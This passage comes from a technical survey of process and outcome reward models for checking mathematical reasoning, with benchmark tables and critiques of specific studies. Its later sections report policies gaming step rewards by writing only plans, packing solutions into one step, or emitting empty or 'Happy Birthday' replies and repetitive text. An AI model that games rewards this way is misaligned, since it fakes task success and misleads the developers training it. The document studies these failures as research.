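| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 73.3% | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 51.0 |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had an incorrect or incomplete explanation. Kong and colleagues chose many of the proofs because an automatic verifier had given inconsistent verdicts on them, so the proofs are harder than an ordinary sample. The results show that a model can score high on ProcessBench and still check advanced proofs unreliably. They are from July 2026, and later models may well do better.

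### Teaching or eliciting

The TIPS results could mean that outcome labels taught the models something about which steps are valid, or that the models could already judge this and the reward only made them do so consistently.

Most of the evidence suggests that TIPS elicits knowledge the model already has. Before TIPS, the thinking model solved 80% of AIME 2026 problems, so it presumably knew enough grade-school arithmetic to find the errors in GSM8K, but its F1 there was only 52.1. One hundred updates on competition-style problems raised the score to 89.5, which looks more like a change in how the model applied its knowledge than new knowledge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen thinking model scored 80.3 without this training.

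Random or incorrect rewards can also improve some models. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) recounts that such rewards made Qwen2.5-Math models substantially better at solving problems, but not Llama or OLMo models. One interpretation is that training brought out knowledge from pretraining. Fan and colleagues found gains with several model families, including SmolLM and Llama-based models, so TIPS does not depend on a peculiarity of Qwen. But a model from any family could already have known how to check mathematics.

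The evidence for teaching is weaker. The control model that trained on solving problems did not improve at finding errors, so reinforcement learning in general does not explain the improvement from rewarding verdicts. Those rewards could still have elicited an existing skill, since only the verdict task gave the model practice in checking. The last-letter experiment is somewhat better evidence, because the verifier improved most when the solver kept changing. A skill that only needed eliciting should not depend much on a supply of new solutions.

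Two experiments could help separate these readings. The simpler one would repeat TIPS with outcome labels chosen by coin toss, a control that Fan and colleagues did not run. If the ProcessBench score rose nearly as much as it did with the real labels, the model would have learned almost nothing from them. The other would sample many responses from the model before training and take the most common position for the first error. If those answers scored as well as the trained model's, training would mainly have made an existing ability more reliable.

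To test whether outcome labels can teach a model to recognise errors, researchers need errors that it cannot already recognise. They could invent a formal system with arbitrary rules, leave the rules out of the prompt and train the model on traces labelled only by whether the final result is right. Before this training, the model should judge steps at about chance. If its step accuracy on new problems rose after training, it must have learned the rules from the labels.

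Misleading labels would also test whether training teaches the verifier to judge steps or only elicits an ability it already had. Suppose many training traces assume the symmetric case without proof and still reach the right answer. If the labels teach step judgment, the verifier should accept that assumption more often after training, whereas if they only elicit an existing ability, it should keep marking the assumption as an error. Elicitation would then be an advantage, because the verifier's standard of validity would not come from the labels or absorb their mistakes.

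It would also limit where the method works. A model can learn to check algebra from textbooks and worked corrections, which already contain a great deal of process supervision from people. There may be few such examples for long-range forecasts or a new field of research, and rewarding correct verdicts would then elicit little checking ability.

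## Tests for surface features: altered solutions and optimisation

A ProcessBench score shows how often a verifier finds the first error, but not which features of the text affect its judgment. A more direct test changes one thing in a problem or solution and scores it again. A good verifier's score should fall if the change introduces an error and barely change if only the wording differs. Verifiers trained on step labels also fail some of these tests, so a failure is evidence against outcome labels only if verifiers trained on other labels pass.

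### Removing or replacing the problem

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement, replaced it with a different problem, or cut half of the solution. Two of their verifiers are useful to compare because both are 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one an ORM and the other a PRM. They don't report where the PRM's step labels came from. The table shows accuracy over four sets of problems when each verifier chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter model. Without a verifier, that model's accuracy was 24.8%.

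| What the verifier saw | ORM | PRM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem and whole solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Whole solution, no problem | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Problem and second half of solution | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Problem and first half of solution | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Whole solution, wrong problem | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Without the problem in the input, the ORM kept 71% of its gain over the baseline and the PRM kept 77%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge a solution more by its internal consistency than by whether it follows from the question.

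The results don't justify such a harsh conclusion. Solutions usually repeat the numbers they need, so someone who saw only the written working could still tell that 42 ÷ 6 is not 8. They would miss only mistakes such as misreading the number of boxes. A verifier that checked the steps would therefore keep much of its accuracy without the problem. The last row shows that both verifiers compare the solution with the problem when they have one, because with the wrong problem they chose no better than chance. In a separate test of the Skywork PRM, changing the numbers in the problem moved the scores more than deleting the problem did. That is also correct behaviour, since the solution no longer answers the question.

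The ORM kept three-quarters of its gain when given only the first half of a solution, which normally doesn't contain the final answer, so it can't have relied only on answers. But an early error lowers both validity and success probability, so this test can't show which of the two the ORM had learned.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) also swapped problems in *Reward Under Attack*, using two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. One was the larger version of Skywork, which estimates the probability of success at each step. The other was the Qwen verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on labels confirmed by both sampled continuations and a language model. Skywork's score typically fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's hardly changed. A solution to another problem may contain no false calculation, but it has almost no chance of answering this one, so a verifier that estimates success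 should give it a low score.

Qwen did better on some solutions with inserted false assumptions. Its score fell by the full amount on many of them but barely changed on many others, whereas Skywork's drops were generally smaller. Each verifier misses errors that the other catches, and the one that learned to locate errors is not consistently better.

### Length and style

Tiwari and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword solutions or change their wordiness without affecting the reasoning. Both verifiers' scores changed by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. This fits poorly with the paper's description of PRMs as "fluency detectors", at least for ordinary solutions.

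Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found the opposite for length. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or having a language model rewrite them more wordily, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. The two studies used different verifiers, and one compared step scores while the other compared a single score for each solution. Small shifts can also matter in practice, because if 16 candidate solutions all score between 0.90 and 0.99, a bonus of 0.05 for length can easily change which one scores highest.

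*CoLD* corrects for this bias with a penalty on length and a second model that estimates how much of the score comes from wordiness. The table shows the effect when verifiers trained on different labels chose among 16 solutions to each MATH problem, generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Verifier | Training labels | Accuracy, before and after | Average length, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
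| The team's own PRM | Human and sampled | 44.8%, 48.0% | 556, 370 |
| Math-Shepherd | Sampled | 46.4%, 47.2% | 459, 332 |
| Qwen | Sampled, confirmed by a language model | 45.0%, 49.0% | 595, 331 |
| EurusPRM, first stage | Final answers | 49.0%, 50.6% | 547, 282 |

Any penalty on length will favour shorter solutions, so the last column proves little. The accuracy column is more informative. Accuracy rose for every verifier after the correction, when it should have fallen if longer solutions were better. The verifier trained on final answers gained less accuracy than two of the other three did, so there is no sign that outcome labels make the bias worse. However, a gain of 1.6 points on 500 problems is only eight problems.

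### Kinds of error

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of error a verifier notices. GPT-4o introduced particular faults into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The test has 6,216 items in nine categories. Eight cover different faults: redundant steps, circular reasoning, false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they don't apply, confident errors, missing conditions and subtly altered statements. The ninth contains only correct solutions, to check that verifiers accept different routes to the same answer. People checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the edits correct.

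The score combines accuracy on sound and faulty steps, and random guessing gets 50. The table shows three of the categories for verifiers whose training labels are known.

| Verifier | Training labels | Redundancy | Contradictions | Missing conditions | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PURE-PRM | Human | 49.2 | 68.8 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Llemma | Human | 49.3 | 47.1 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | Sampled | 44.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 47.0 |
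| Qwen | Sampled, confirmed by a language model | 49.0 | 67.3 | 57.6 | 65.5 |
| People | – | 80.2 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

All four verifiers have about 7 billion parameters. The two trained on human labels differ by 13 points, more than the gap between Llemma and Math-Shepherd, so the underlying model and the training method must matter a lot. None of the four was trained on final answers alone.

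The low scores on redundancy are not evidence that verifiers assess validity poorly. A redundant step is true and follows from what came before, so a verifier that checks only validity should accept it. The step also barely changes the probability of success, so a verifier that estimates that probability should accept it too.

Other failures are harder to excuse. One item asks for a product of four expressions with cosines. The solution takes an unnecessary detour through a formula for sums of sines, where it wrongly replaces the sine of 45 degrees with 1, then abandons the detour and gives the right answer. Math-Shepherd's verifier scored the false calculation 73.8 out of 100. That score is a reasonable estimate of success, because the mistake didn't affect the answer, but it is wrong as a judgment of validity. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a PRM gave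 0.973 to a step that required a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. The solution's final answer was wrong, so the score was a poor estimate of success as well.

Several verifiers were also biased towards accepting steps. The PRM that Xu and colleagues had compared with an ORM accepted 95% of sound steps on *PRMBench* but rejected only 13% of faulty ones. This bias may partly explain why verifiers can choose solutions well and still miss most errors, since it need not affect how they rank solutions. Across seven verifiers, Song and colleagues found almost no correlation between *PRMBench* scores and accuracy in choosing among eight solutions.

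Math-Shepherd's verifier and another PRM, ReasonEval, also detected later errors more often than earlier ones, while proprietary language models prompted with the same task did about equally well at every position. This pattern would be expected if the verifiers estimate the probability of success, because an early error leaves more room for a repair. But they could also have learned that steps near the end of a solution are more often wrong. Inserting the same error at different points in one solution would help to separate these explanations.

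None of these tests varies a problem's difficulty while keeping the step the same. This matters because difficulty is the confounder that an outcome-trained verifier is most likely to learn.

### Probes of internal activations

A verifier's internal activations may contain information that its score doesn't use. Researchers look for it with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the activations. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) applies linear probes to a language model that judges programs. One probe predicts whether the program is correct, and another predicts whether the model's verdict is correct. *HSRM* (2026) instead builds a verifier from a solver's activations at the end of each step. Neither design tests what an ORM has learned.

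A similar experiment on an ORM could train one probe to predict whether the steps so far are valid and another to predict eventual success, then compare them on flawed prefixes that usually lead to right answers. If the validity probe were accurate on those prefixes, the ORM would contain the information needed to judge the steps, even if its scores tracked eventual success. The experimenter would need to run the same probes on the model before outcome training, since it may already have contained that information.

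### Reinforcement learning against an ORM

Editing a solution tests only the weaknesses an experimenter thinks of. Reinforcement learning searches more widely because it rewards the policy for any text that scores well. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that PRMs should be judged by their effect on the policies trained with them.

Uesato and colleagues ran the earliest test of this kind on GSM8K. They trained each policy for up to five rounds to imitate solutions selected from its own output. In two versions, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and they selected either those with right answers or the one that the ORM scored highest. In a third version, the policy wrote 96 candidates for each step, and a PRM trained partly on human labels chose which one to continue from. Some policies started from a model with only five worked examples in its prompt, and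 others from a model trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions.

| Starting model | Trained to satisfy | Final verifier | Trace error (range) | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five examples | Final answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) | 16.6% |
| Five examples | ORM | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions | Final answers | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) | 12.7% |
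| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) | 12.9% |

As before, trace error covers only traces with right answers, and the ranges reflect disagreement between raters, not sampling error.

Uesato and colleagues emphasise the fall from 12.4% to 5.5%, which they attribute to the ORM having learned to imitate step-by-step feedback. The ranges make this less convincing. Both raters marked an error in about four of 200 traces (2.1%) from the policy trained on final answers and about five of 200 (2.6%) from the policy trained on the ORM, so all of the improvement is in traces that only one rater faulted. Some of these may have been oddly worded rather than clearly wrong. In one published example, the policy trained on final answers reaches the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

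Comparing 5.5% with the PRM-trained policy's 3.8% is also misleading, because the two policies started from different models. Among policies that started from human solutions, trace error was between 3.4% and 3.8% whether training used final answers, the ORM or the PRM. Changing the starting model, along with minor details of training, reduced the error of the policy trained on final answers from 12.4% to 3.7%. The human-written solutions therefore probably improved the reasoning more than the choice of reward.

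The experiment is better evidence that the policy did not exploit the ORM. When answers were chosen by majority vote, without a verifier, training on the ORM reduced wrong answers from 22.3% to 17.8%, about the same as training on the PRM (17.6%). If the policy had learned to write solutions that scored well on the ORM without being correct, wrong answers should have become more common. But imitating the best of 96 samples for a few rounds optimises only mildly against a verifier, while later experiments used hundreds of updates.

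### Adding step scores or taking the minimum

In those later experiments, the rule for combining step scores made a large difference. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to reward 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in a trace, but their method, PURE, values a trace by its lowest step score.

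The table uses invented scores to show the difference. In it, the PRM gives each general planning step 0.9, each sound calculation 0.7 and each flawed calculation −0.4 or −0.5.

| Trace | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan and sound solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Plan and flawed solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.4, −0.5 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| Plan only | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
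| Plan of six steps, no solution | 0.9 six times | 5.4 | 0.9 |

When step scores are summed, a policy can get more reward than a sound solution earns simply by planning for longer. Extra steps can never raise the minimum score.

The two rules also assign credit differently within a trace. Training credits each step with the rewards from that step onward. For the flawed solution, the sum gives the five steps credits of 1.8, 0.9, 0, −0.9 and −0.5. Training therefore makes the first planning steps more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely. With the minimum, all five steps get −0.5, so the planning earns no reward when the solution after it fails.

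Cheng and colleagues apply the minimum without rewriting the training code by weighting the step rewards and then adding them up as usual. They use the same kind of softmax weighting as Jia and colleagues, with a temperature of 0.1, but give the largest weight to the lowest reward.

In the experiments, training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates, even with answer checks on a tenth of the problems. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics tests had fallen to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training with the minimum was stable for over 200 updates. But when the PRM was the only source of reward, the policy started to exploit it at around update 270, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment without answer checks. This may be because, as in the example above, a plan with no solution still has a higher minimum than a sound solution. The incentive to stop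 early therefore remains, although the policy takes longer to find it.

### How policies game step rewards

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which policies exploited the PRM. Some wrote only plans. Others put a whole solution into one very long step, because a badly chosen baseline penalised responses with more steps. In the late failures under the minimum rule, the policy replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing.

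Even a perfect judge of validity would accept the empty replies. A trace that asserts nothing contains no errors, so every prefix of it is valid. A verifier that recovered validity exactly and nothing else would therefore be an inadequate reward for training a policy. To reject empty replies, the reward must also depend on whether the trace solves the problem, which final-answer labels measure.

Tiwari and colleagues found a related difference when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems using only PRM scores. With Qwen's verifier as the reward, the policy learned to avoid errors by writing very little. With Skywork, which estimates success, it learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the team attributes 43% of the rise to style. A model of that size would solve few AIME problems anyway, so the low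 accuracy is less surprising than the high scores. The results also help explain why it was falsely reassuring that rewording barely changed the verifiers' scores. GPT-4o's edits kept to ordinary writing, whereas the policy could move towards whatever unusual text scored best. When the team searched directly for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, the smallest Skywork model was highly vulnerable, the larger one was much less so, and Qwen's verifier was resistant.

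Policies can exploit the way a reward counts steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) rewarded policies for the share of their steps that a verifier accepted. The policies learned to put the whole solution inside a single step marker, so that one accepted step earned the full reward. The developers had trained the verifier without ground-truth answers, so outcome labels did not cause this failure.

### Updating the verifier during training

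Developers can respond to these failures by updating the verifier during training. PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, trains the policy and an implicit PRM together. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how the policy generates several solutions to each problem, and their final answers provide new labels for the PRM. The policy update then combines the PRM's step rewards with a reward for the final answer, each measured against the other solutions to the same problem.

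Updating the PRM on outcome labels should remove many shortcuts soon after the policy finds them. If the policy starts writing confident filler that the PRM scores highly, its answers become wrong, and the next updates lower the filler's score. But these updates can't remove a shortcut that usually leads to right answers, such as assuming the symmetric case without proof.

PRIME also inherits a weakness from Yuan and colleagues' implicit method. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that such a PRM learns to fit a score for the whole trace, but its users rely on its scores for prefixes. Fresh outcome labels don't correct this mismatch, because they also apply only to whole traces.

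Cheng and colleagues compared their own runs to a model trained with PRIME, all starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The last column, computed from their results, leaves out AMC23, a set of competition problems on which scores varied widely.

| Reward | Average, five tests | Average without AMC23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Final answers | 48.3% | 45.3% |
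| PRM, minimum rule | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM, minimum rule, with answers for a tenth of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| PRIME | 48.9% | 46.7% |

PRIME therefore achieves about the same accuracy as training on final answers alone. The results don't show whether its policy reasons more soundly, because the tests check only answers. PRIME also uses the final-answer reward directly, so its stability is not evidence that recovered step rewards would be safe by themselves.

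### Adding answer checks

Another response is to combine step rewards with answer checks, as PURE does in the fourth row. Using known answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable and gave the best overall average. Most of the five-point lead over training on final answers comes from AMC23, where the combination got nine more of the 40 problems right. It also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with two other Qwen models, so some benefit is likely. Training with process rewards also reached the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the updates.

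However, answer checks don't rule out exploitation. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in another run, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that passed the check because they still ended in right answers. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating such responses as wrong helped little, because the policy shifted to forms of repetition that the filter missed.

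Some methods give process rewards only when the final answer is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the reasoning behind a program only if the program runs correctly. This prevents a policy from earning process rewards with empty or irrelevant text, and the step scores can still favour sound reasoning among solutions that work. Outcome labels don't distinguish between these solutions, so a process reward that merely estimates success would add little.

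### The same weakness with human labels

The last reply is that policies also exploit verifiers trained on human labels. The PRM that rewarded "Happy Birthday" was trained on PRM800K and scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best earlier result that Cheng and colleagues cite. Exploitation is therefore a general problem with using a learned verifier as a reward, so the failures described here are not evidence against outcome labels in particular.

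They also don't show that outcome-trained verifiers are equally robust. That would require training the same policy against two verifiers that differ only in their labels, and increasing the optimisation pressure until one of them fails. Uesato and colleagues came closest to this test. Their policies that started from human solutions had similar error rates whether they were trained on the ORM or the PRM. But that PRM was a lightly fine-tuned copy of an ORM, so the two may well have shared most of their weaknesses.
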